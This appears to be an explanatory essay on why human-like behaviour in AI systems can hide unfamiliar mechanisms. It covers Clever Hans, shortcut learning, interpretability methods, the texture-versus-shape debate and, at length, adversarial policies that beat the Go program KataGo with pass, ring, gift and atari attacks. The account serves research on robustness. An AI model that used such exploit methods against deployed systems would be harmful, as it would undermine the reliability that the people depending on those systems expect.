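# When human-like outputs mislead us about non-human internals in AI systems

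## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

AI systems often produce the answers, moves or explanations that a competent person would. People tend to assume that the system works these out as a person does, and that it will keep behaving like a person when conditions change. Researchers can check this by recording and altering the numbers a system computes on the way to an answer. They have sometimes found something close to the human method, but often they have found a mechanism (the computation that turns an input into an output) that no person uses.

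The standard warning example is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited daily in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and named the weekday on which a date fell. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Even his manner looked human. He tapped faster when the number was large, as if to get a dull job over with, and sometimes he seemed about to add one tap too many, then think better of it. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

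That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with experiments he reports in *Clever Hans*. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When only Hans could see a number card, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests; when the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when the tests were repeated with questioners who knew the answer. Pfungst then used large blinders. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could.

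Hans was watching people's heads. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head gave a tiny involuntary jerk upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. The behaviour that looked human came from the same cues. Von Osten bent further forward for large numbers, and a deeper bend made Hans tap faster. Hans seemed to have second thoughts when the jerk came a moment late, with his hoof already on its way down.

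Hans's admirers had already noticed that he did badly with questioners who did not know the answer. They thought he had lost respect for those questioners.

### Three claims in one

The belief in Hans ran together three claims, and people run the same three together when they judge AI systems:

- The system answers like a person on the tests.
- It computes its answers like a person.
- It will generalise like a person.

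A test of outputs measures behavioural human-likeness, which is how closely a system's answers, errors or explanations match people's on some set of inputs. Human-like generalisation also requires the system to respond to new *kinds* of input as a competent person would, including failing where a person would fail.

Among people, the three claims are usually true together, which is why the inference feels so natural. Konigsberg (2026) makes this point in *Beyond Behavior* against Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to treat a machine as thinking if its conversation could pass for a person's. Turing defended this by arguing that we cannot inspect other people's minds either. Konigsberg replies that when another person reports pain, we also know that they have a nervous system like ours, a similar childhood and the same evolutionary history. Their behaviour is therefore only part of our evidence,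 and we lack the rest when we judge a machine.

Two programs can give the same answers by different computations. Suppose one program adds two numbers by the ordinary rule, while another holds a table of the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and looks up the last digit of each number it receives. They agree on all single digits, so no test limited to single digits can tell them apart. Given 12 + 7, however, the rule returns 19 and the table returns 9. The same problem arises with any finite test. For example, the formulas 2n and 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) give the same results for n = 1, 2 and 3, because the extra term is zero there, but at n = 4 they give 8 and 14. In a 1981 argument that Konigsberg retells, the philosopher Ned Block claimed that a large enough table of replies could in principle pass for an intelligent speaker without doing any reasoning.

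*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

Human-like computation doesn't guarantee human-like generalisation either, though people notice this less. A program could add in columns and carry digits exactly as a schoolchild does, but read the digits through a camera that cannot detect blue ink. It would fail on easy sums written in blue, yet correctly add sixty-digit numbers where a child would lose track. A system can share one part of its mechanism with people and differ in the parts around it, or use the human method on some inputs and another method on others.

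A system can generalise as humans do without having a human-like mechanism, just as a clockwork clock and a digital clock will both show the right time tomorrow. Knowing the mechanism lets us predict *which* changes will matter. For example, anyone who knows that the horse Clever Hans gets his answers to arithmetic questions by watching the questioner's head can predict that he will fail if blinders block his view.

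### The logical slip

The two clocks come from *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023), which sets out the faulty argument formally and criticises its use in the branch of neuroscience that uses artificial networks as models of the brain. Let P stand for "the model's outputs or activity correlate with human data" and Q for "the model does what humans do". It is defensible to say that Q implies P, because a model that worked as we do would match our data. Work in the field often reads as if P implied Q, though hardly anyone would defend that if asked. Inferring Q from P and "Q implies P" is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, if Hans could add, he would tap seven for 3 plus 4, but the fact that he taps seven doesn't prove he can add.

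Guest and Martin also point out that the field applies its rule in only one direction, counting a match with humans as evidence for a model but treating a mismatch as something to fix. If correlating with human data really implied that a model does what humans do, then a model that plainly does not do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Image-recognition networks mislabel adversarial images, which are pictures altered in ways people cannot see or pictures that look meaningless to people. Yet researchers say the model needs some adjustment, rather than concluding that the whole correlation was an illusion.

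A fair reply is that science could hardly do without inference to the best explanation, which has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin concede the main premise of this reply. The fallacy objection therefore refutes only the claim that matching behaviour *proves* a matching mechanism. How much a match should raise our confidence is a question of probability, and depends on how many rival mechanisms would have produced the same match.

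*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies the same caution to people. Someone's judgements can fit the rules of logic, or Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, without that person's mind running those rules. The rules may only describe the problem well, while a quite different process approximates the solution. The claim that an AI system "computes like a person" is therefore about how two systems work, and nobody has fully worked out either.

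### What training selects for

The way engineers make AI systems gives us a specific reason to expect unfamiliar mechanisms in them. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. The numbers the units produce for a given input are the network's activations.

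Engineers start with random weights, feed in an example, and score the gap between the network's output and the output they wanted. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would shrink the gap. The training program makes all these small changes, moves on to more examples, and repeats this a great many times. In symbols, it looks for weights w that make the following quantity small:

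L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one of N example inputs, y_i is the desired output, f_w(x_i) is the network's actual output, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two outputs. The formula doesn't include how the network reaches its output, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on the N examples get the same score, even if one makes the network add and the other makes it look up the answers in a table.

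Von Osten's teaching had the same flaw. He gave Hans bread and carrots for correct tapping and believed he was rewarding arithmetic. Pfungst's book quotes a Frankfurt newspaper that correctly guessed, before the decisive experiments, that the horse had learned "something quite different".

A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs it learned from. Engineers usually collect one body of data, set aside a random share for testing, and train on the rest. A good score on the test share shows that the network has done more than memorise its examples. But both shares come from the same collection, so any accidental pattern in one is also in the other. Only inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call "out of distribution", can reveal that a network has relied on such a pattern.

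Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this failure its usual name. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on something other than what the task was meant to measure. Their toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because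 it had been sorting by position.

A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals not represented in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues report that it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Rules that fit the data equally well get the same score, so other factors determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues list the network's architecture, its data, the penalty formula and the procedure for adjusting the weights. The usual procedure favours simple functions, and the usual penalty for sorting tasks does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one easy clue. Architecture can make a shortcut impossible. A convolutional network, which processes an image by repeatedly combining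 small neighbourhoods, could not have sorted the stars and moons by position.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the task's designers intended and on whether the rule still works when conditions change, not simply on whether a human would use it. People also take shortcuts, such as cramming for a multiple-choice exam, and a rule no human would use is not a shortcut if it works everywhere. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on claims of high-level ability, but it is not evidence about any particular network.

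Two networks can agree on every possible input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors to a website bred the first network over many generations by picking the images they liked. The researchers trained the second, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first network's picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing certain single weights alters the width of the mouth or makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the last layer, and changing a weight smears the picture. No test of outputs could tell the two networks apart as they stand, but the difference would begin to matter if someone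 trained them further. The study used toy networks and a handful of images, so it shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in large models.

### Three ways of finding a mechanism

The simplest method, which Pfungst used, is to change the input and watch the output. A good test uses an input for which two candidate rules predict different outputs. For example, the questioner asks Hans for "3 plus 4" but keeps his head down until the 14th tap, so Hans should stop at 7 if he is adding and at 14 if he is responding to the head movement. Such a test can show that the output depends on a given feature of the input, but it reveals little about the steps in between, and the experimenter has to think of the right alternative explanation. Schillings, one of Hans's supporters, tried to distract the horse with movements, saw no effect and ruled out visual signals, but he had used the wrong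 movements. Poorly executed changes also mislead. When Schillings used blinders that were too small, he still got correct answers half the time.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some piece of information, such as the colour of an object or whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in a form that a simple model can extract. That doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) notes that probing does not establish causal relationships. A recording from Hans's auditory nerve would presumably have contained the spoken question, yet he tapped just as well when nobody had asked one. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in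 a form too complex for the probe to extract.

To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change those activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the basic technique, activation patching, as running the network on an input where the behaviour occurs and on an altered input where it does not, copying one internal state from the first run into the second, and checking whether the behaviour returns. If it does, that state can cause the behaviour. One such result is weak evidence. The evidence is strong when patching a component restores the behaviour, removing the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all of this holds on new examples.

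Interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a patch can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Suppose the network's natural states fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge, but a patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other produces (r, r), which is about 1.4r from zero and so outside the circle. There the patch may activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these may produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see. Grant and colleagues found such displaced states with all three common methods they examined. They stress that the displacement is often harmless, for instance when the later layers ignore it.

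Patching one component at a time can also hide how components work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows this most simply with a component A that feeds a component B. A normally has the value a₀, and B responds to any value a with ma + c. Suppose the true mechanism contains the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), where b is B's value. Patching only A lets B settle at ma + c, so the second bracket is zero. Patching only B leaves A at a₀, so the first bracket is zero. The term can therefore be detected only by patching both. In 185 runs on three language models, patching one component at a time never completely hid such interactions, but in 171 of the runs patching both made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible. Missing the interaction may matter little in some cases. In one well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small,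 an early OpenAI language model, changing the upstream component altered the downstream one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

Even a careful set of interventions covers a finite number of inputs, so the problem of the two adding programs also arises inside the network. A circuit that produces the answer on one family of prompts may be inactive on another, where the network computes the same kind of answer in a different way.

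## Go programs that beat champions and misjudge circular groups

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. David Wu created it and released it in 2019, and for years players practised against it and used it to check their own games. Researchers then showed that it misjudges one kind of position so badly that a person who knows how to exploit this can beat it almost every time.

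In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the empty points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The winner holds more of the board, counting both stones and the empty points they surround.

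Much of the skill in Go is judging, long before any capture, which groups will survive. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in one eye while the other is open has no liberties. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually wins the race to capture.

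### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the network's two main outputs for a position are its guesses at the best next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time and using the network to evaluate it. Each addition is a "visit", so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

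To decide where the tree should grow next, the search starts at the current position and repeatedly steps to the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's estimates over the part of the tree that begins with c, P(c) is the probability the network gives to c, n(c) is the size of that part of the tree, and N is the size of the whole tree below the position where the choice arises. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried, and the constant α sets the balance between them. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest value. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

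KataGo trains by playing against itself. Because the search plays better than the network alone, training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

KataGo's strength and some of its outputs made it natural to assume that it had human players' concept of a living group. It beats ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and no person plays Go at that level while misjudging which groups are alive. One of KataGo's outputs predicts which player will own each point of the board, and another marks stones as dead or alive so that KataGo can agree on the score with people on Go servers.

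### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed, and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't read those weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search used the network's actual replies. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game at first, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough, and finally gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

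The adversary first found the pass attack, which won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The adversary took one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's part of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the stray stones still in place, where they cancelled the territory around them. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by 86. Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo follow the human custom of ignoring obviously dead stones, and KataGo had trained under the scoring rules it lost by. Both facts count against the suspicion some people had that KataGo lost because it was following that custom. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

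When the researchers trained the adversary again, against a version of KataGo with the no-early-passing rule, it learned the cyclic attack. In a typical game described by the team's Go expert, the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary begins a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo can still save the ring and keep a huge lead, with moves that the expert thinks someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring. Typically its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

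With no search, KataGo lost every game to this attack. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

More search helps only slowly because the search relies on the network's estimates. If the network gives a lost position a 99% chance of winning, V(c) stays high for the moves that lead there, and the search is unlikely to favor the rescuing move until some branch of the tree reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten lost games at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, it ranked a losing move first in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had also adapted to deeper search. It captured the ring about 6.4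 moves after KataGo's last chance in games against weaker search, and about 8.4 moves after in games against ten million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

### Why the adversary isn't simply stronger

The adversary beats KataGo despite being worse at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points playing black and 65.5 playing white. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

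The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players, and those players would beat the adversary. This loop is non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. The three results could not all hold if each player's strength were a single number and the stronger player usually won, so at least one of them must depend on a particular weakness of a particular player. Since the adversary loses to nearly everyone else, its wins over KataGo come from a weakness in KataGo.

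Non-transitive results also occur among people, since some players' styles suit them against certain opponents. The gap here is unusually large, with a beginner-level adversary reliably beating a superhuman program. The win also depends closely on the opponent. Partway through training, as the adversary got better at beating strong versions of KataGo, it got worse against a weak early one. The weak version kept making unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

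A person can learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and a separate program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The flaw is therefore general enough for a person to describe and reuse, and it is not confined to KataGo. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

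### Counting liberties round a ring

Wu has offered an explanation based on how convolutional networks move information. Each layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone travels one step per layer. KataGo also has parts that summarise the whole board at once, but these summaries don't record which stones are connected to each other.

Wu suggested that the network learns to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone's message to a neighbour is the number of liberties it touches itself, plus whatever its *other* neighbours have reported:

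message from i to j = (liberties of i) + (messages to i from all its neighbours except j)

Each stone's estimate is its own liberties plus all the messages it receives. Leaving out j prevents a total from being sent straight back to the stone it came from.

For example, if four stones in a row, A, B, C and D, touch 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, the group has 4. Going right, A passes 1 to B, B passes 1 + 0 = 1 to C, and C passes 1 + 2 = 3 to D. D adds its own 1 and gets 4, which is correct. Going left, D passes 1 to C, C passes 3 to B, and B passes 3 to A, which adds its own 1 and also gets 4. After that the messages stop changing, so extra layers don't affect the count. The method also works for any branching group, as long as the branches don't join to form a loop.

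If we bend the row into a square so that D also touches A, and keep the liberties the same, A's liberty goes to B, C and D and then returns to A as if it were new. This happens because the messages don't record where a total began. Liberties also reach A from both directions.

| Rounds of messages | A's estimate in the row | A's estimate in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
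| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 |

Every full lap adds 8, which is the true total of 4 counted once in each direction. The equations for the ring have no solution, because following one message m all the way round gives m = m + 4. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so its count would eventually stop, but at too high a number. A group that appears to have too many liberties looks safe, which is the mistake KataGo makes.

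The square only illustrates the arithmetic. Wu expects the network to judge small rings correctly, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such shapes are common in training. Large rings with nothing else to make them safe probably appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. A method that miscounts only those rings is almost always right, and a correct method would be harder to learn and would use more of the network. Wu was over 70% confident that this account was broadly right, but said the details might differ.

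The best evidence for this explanation comes from tests that break the ring. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one or two stones so that a ring no longer closed, without changing the liberty counts, the best next moves or the fate of any group. A player would judge the two boards alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. Wu found the same in his own test positions, where KataGo judged surrounded groups correctly as long as the surrounding stones did not form a closed ring. These tests show that the closed ring itself causes the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

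The researchers also compared the network's activations on the paired boards. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point of the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was closed, and no earlier layer showed anything similar. The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions. They showed no such difference when the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken. But Wang and colleagues did not alter these activations to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. They think the fault may begin earlier, since the difference between the versions trained on rings and the others is clearest from about layer 21.

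Two facts fit the explanation less well. First, KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input from a hand-written routine, because Go programs sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured. The network therefore doesn't need to count a ring's current liberties. If Wu is right, it must be using the neighbour-to-neighbour method for something less direct, such as judging how safe the group will be several moves later. Second, midway through its training, the adversary was beating KataGo's network with large groups that were nearly out of liberties and usually not rings, although this attack failed once KataGo searched even moderately.

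In the later Go Magic interview, Wu says that people aren't entirely sure why the networks fail, and describes another rule of thumb that breaks down on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false by this rule, but the group lives because its stones connect around the loop. On its own, though, this rule would make a network underestimate a ring's chances of survival, whereas KataGo overestimates them in the cyclic attack.

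### Attempts to repair the flaw

Adding examples of rings to KataGo's training did not fix the weakness, which suggests that KataGo lacked more than a few examples. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

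In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo against it. The second was replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which each point on the board can use information directly from every other point. They then trained new adversaries against each resulting system.

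| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Atari | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
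| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, the adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The atari attack, named after the Go term for a group with one liberty left, almost stopped working when the program searched more.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024) shows KataGo needlessly letting the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But taking one back would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids, and the delay lets the adversary revive a group that had been dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The added ring positions had not fixed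 this second weakness.

In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the program's training games were against the latest adversary. In each round the program learned to beat that adversary, usually more than 95% of the time when it had enough search, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. Then the next adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, and began winning again. Tseng and colleagues note that these changes are subtle to people and barely make the rings harder to defend. A player who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the next, but the network seems to have learned about particular rings, and what it learned transfers unevenly to new ones.

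### What the transformer result does to Wu's explanation

Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have copied the flaw from a convolutional program. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. The original adversary plays at a beginner's level, so these wins suggest that the two kinds of network share a weakness.

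The researchers conclude that convolution does not cause the flaw, and they suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may settle on a flawed way of judging groups that neither side exploits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter who had blamed convolution conceded the point, though he thought the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Wu replied that it still targeted a cyclic group.

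The result refutes the idea that the flaw arises only because a convolutional network must pass information between neighbours, but Wu's account of what KataGo's own network does could still be right. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer can also learn to count from neighbour to neighbour, and if rings are rare in its games, training does little to produce a more reliable method. It may equally have learned some other rule that fails on the same shapes.

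Architecture still seems to affect how bad the flaw is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Its squared error in recognising circular patterns was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a purely convolutional network, and an adversary's attacks succeeded 24% of the time instead of 70%. The attack comparison used only 24 games, and the adversary had not trained against the new network. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that an adversary trained against it would do better.

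KataGo announced its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026 and began using transformers for training games in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The announcements give no results on circular groups. The ratings don't show whether transformers judge these groups better, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and networks that share a weakness rarely exploit it in each other. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups for added examples to cover.

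### Objections

The cyclic adversary used about a million games and about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The flaw was hard to discover, which explains why years of use by professionals had not exposed it. A search this large might find some weakness in any player, but its size is not evidence that this flaw is a human one. Once the adversary had found the trick, Pelrine could learn it from game records, and beginners could avoid it without knowing that it existed. Later attacks also needed less computing power than the defences they beat. One retrained adversary went from winning no games to winning 92%, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had needed.

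People have exploitable habits too, but nobody can stop a professional from learning while playing a million games against them, so nobody knows what an adversary would find that way. Part of KataGo's trouble is that it does not learn between games, whereas a person who lost a large ring once would be on guard the next time. Wu also points out that looped groups fool people at first. People need fewer examples than KataGo to recover, and often a few are enough. The claim that any competent player would save the ring on first meeting it depends mostly on the judgement of the team's own expert, although the adversary's low rank after 2,300 public games supports it. The adversary chose its moves in those games as if its opponents were KataGo, so it may have won fewer games than it could have.

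The rarity of large rings in training explains why self-play never corrected KataGo's misjudgment of them, but not why KataGo needed the correction. The most serious objection to the view that KataGo judges groups in an unfamiliar way is that rarity explains everything, since a network will naturally misjudge a large ring if it has hardly ever seen one. But large rings are rare for people too. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and makes news in the Go world. Players can cope because their rule, that a group dies when it runs out of liberties, applies to a group of any shape. Wang and colleagues think that far more training on such positions might mean that finding the attack takes too much computation. Even so, a network that trained against ring-building adversaries in nearly a fifth of its games still lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

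## Image classifiers and the dispute over texture and shape

Image recognition allows more direct comparisons between people and networks than Go does, because researchers can easily show both the same pictures. Much of this work concerns convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2010s these networks became about as accurate as people at naming the objects in ordinary photographs. Many researchers thought the networks recognized objects mainly by shape, as people do.

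Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, review the evidence for the belief that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape. These networks combine small neighbourhoods of an image layer by layer, so it seemed natural that early layers would find edges, middle layers would assemble them into wheels and windows, and late layers would assemble those into cars. Visualisations of the late layers often highlighted parts of objects. In 2016 Kubilius and colleagues compared networks with people in a long series of experiments and concluded that the networks had learned human-like representations of shape. The networks also predicted activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway better than any other model.

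Other findings did not fit the view that networks recognise objects by their shape. The networks did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture, and they still recognised pictures whose overall layout researchers had destroyed. Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches of an image without using how the patches are arranged. With patches 9 pixels wide, which can show fur but not the outline of a cat, a BagNet had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With 33-pixel patches it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network. A network could therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without recognising shapes, though this didn't show whether ordinary networks worked that way.

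### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture indicate the same category. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. To separate the two cues, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

They used a technique called style transfer. A program runs a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin through a trained convolutional network. For the cat, it keeps the activations at each position, which record roughly what is where. For the skin, it keeps only how strongly each pair of features occurs together, summed over the whole picture:

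G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the activation of feature i at position p. Shuffling the positions would leave G unchanged, so G describes the texture and discards the layout. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations match both the cat's layout and the skin's G, which produces a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for the skin alone and "tabby cat" 71.1% for the cat alone. For the combined image, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

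The full experiment used 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and bottle. The researchers chose only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure, called shape bias, is

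shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The researchers then tested whether the cause lay in the networks' design or in their training data. They gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Training on the stylised pictures also forced the network to use more than small patches. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylised version.

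The retrained network also generalised better to other kinds of pictures. Its top five predictions included the right category for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any. For the standard ResNet-50 tested on stylised pictures, the figure was only 16.4%. The retrained network was also more robust to almost every distortion the researchers tried, apart from blur. However, its first prediction was right for only 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

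Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet training, not the convolutional design, caused the texture bias. Texture was enough to classify most ImageNet pictures correctly, so training put little pressure on the networks to use anything else. For several years, the usual summary was that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape.

### Objections to the images

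*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that summary. The "textures" in the test images also carry colour and pieces of shape. The bottle texture, for instance, consists of many bottles side by side. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence across the picture receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

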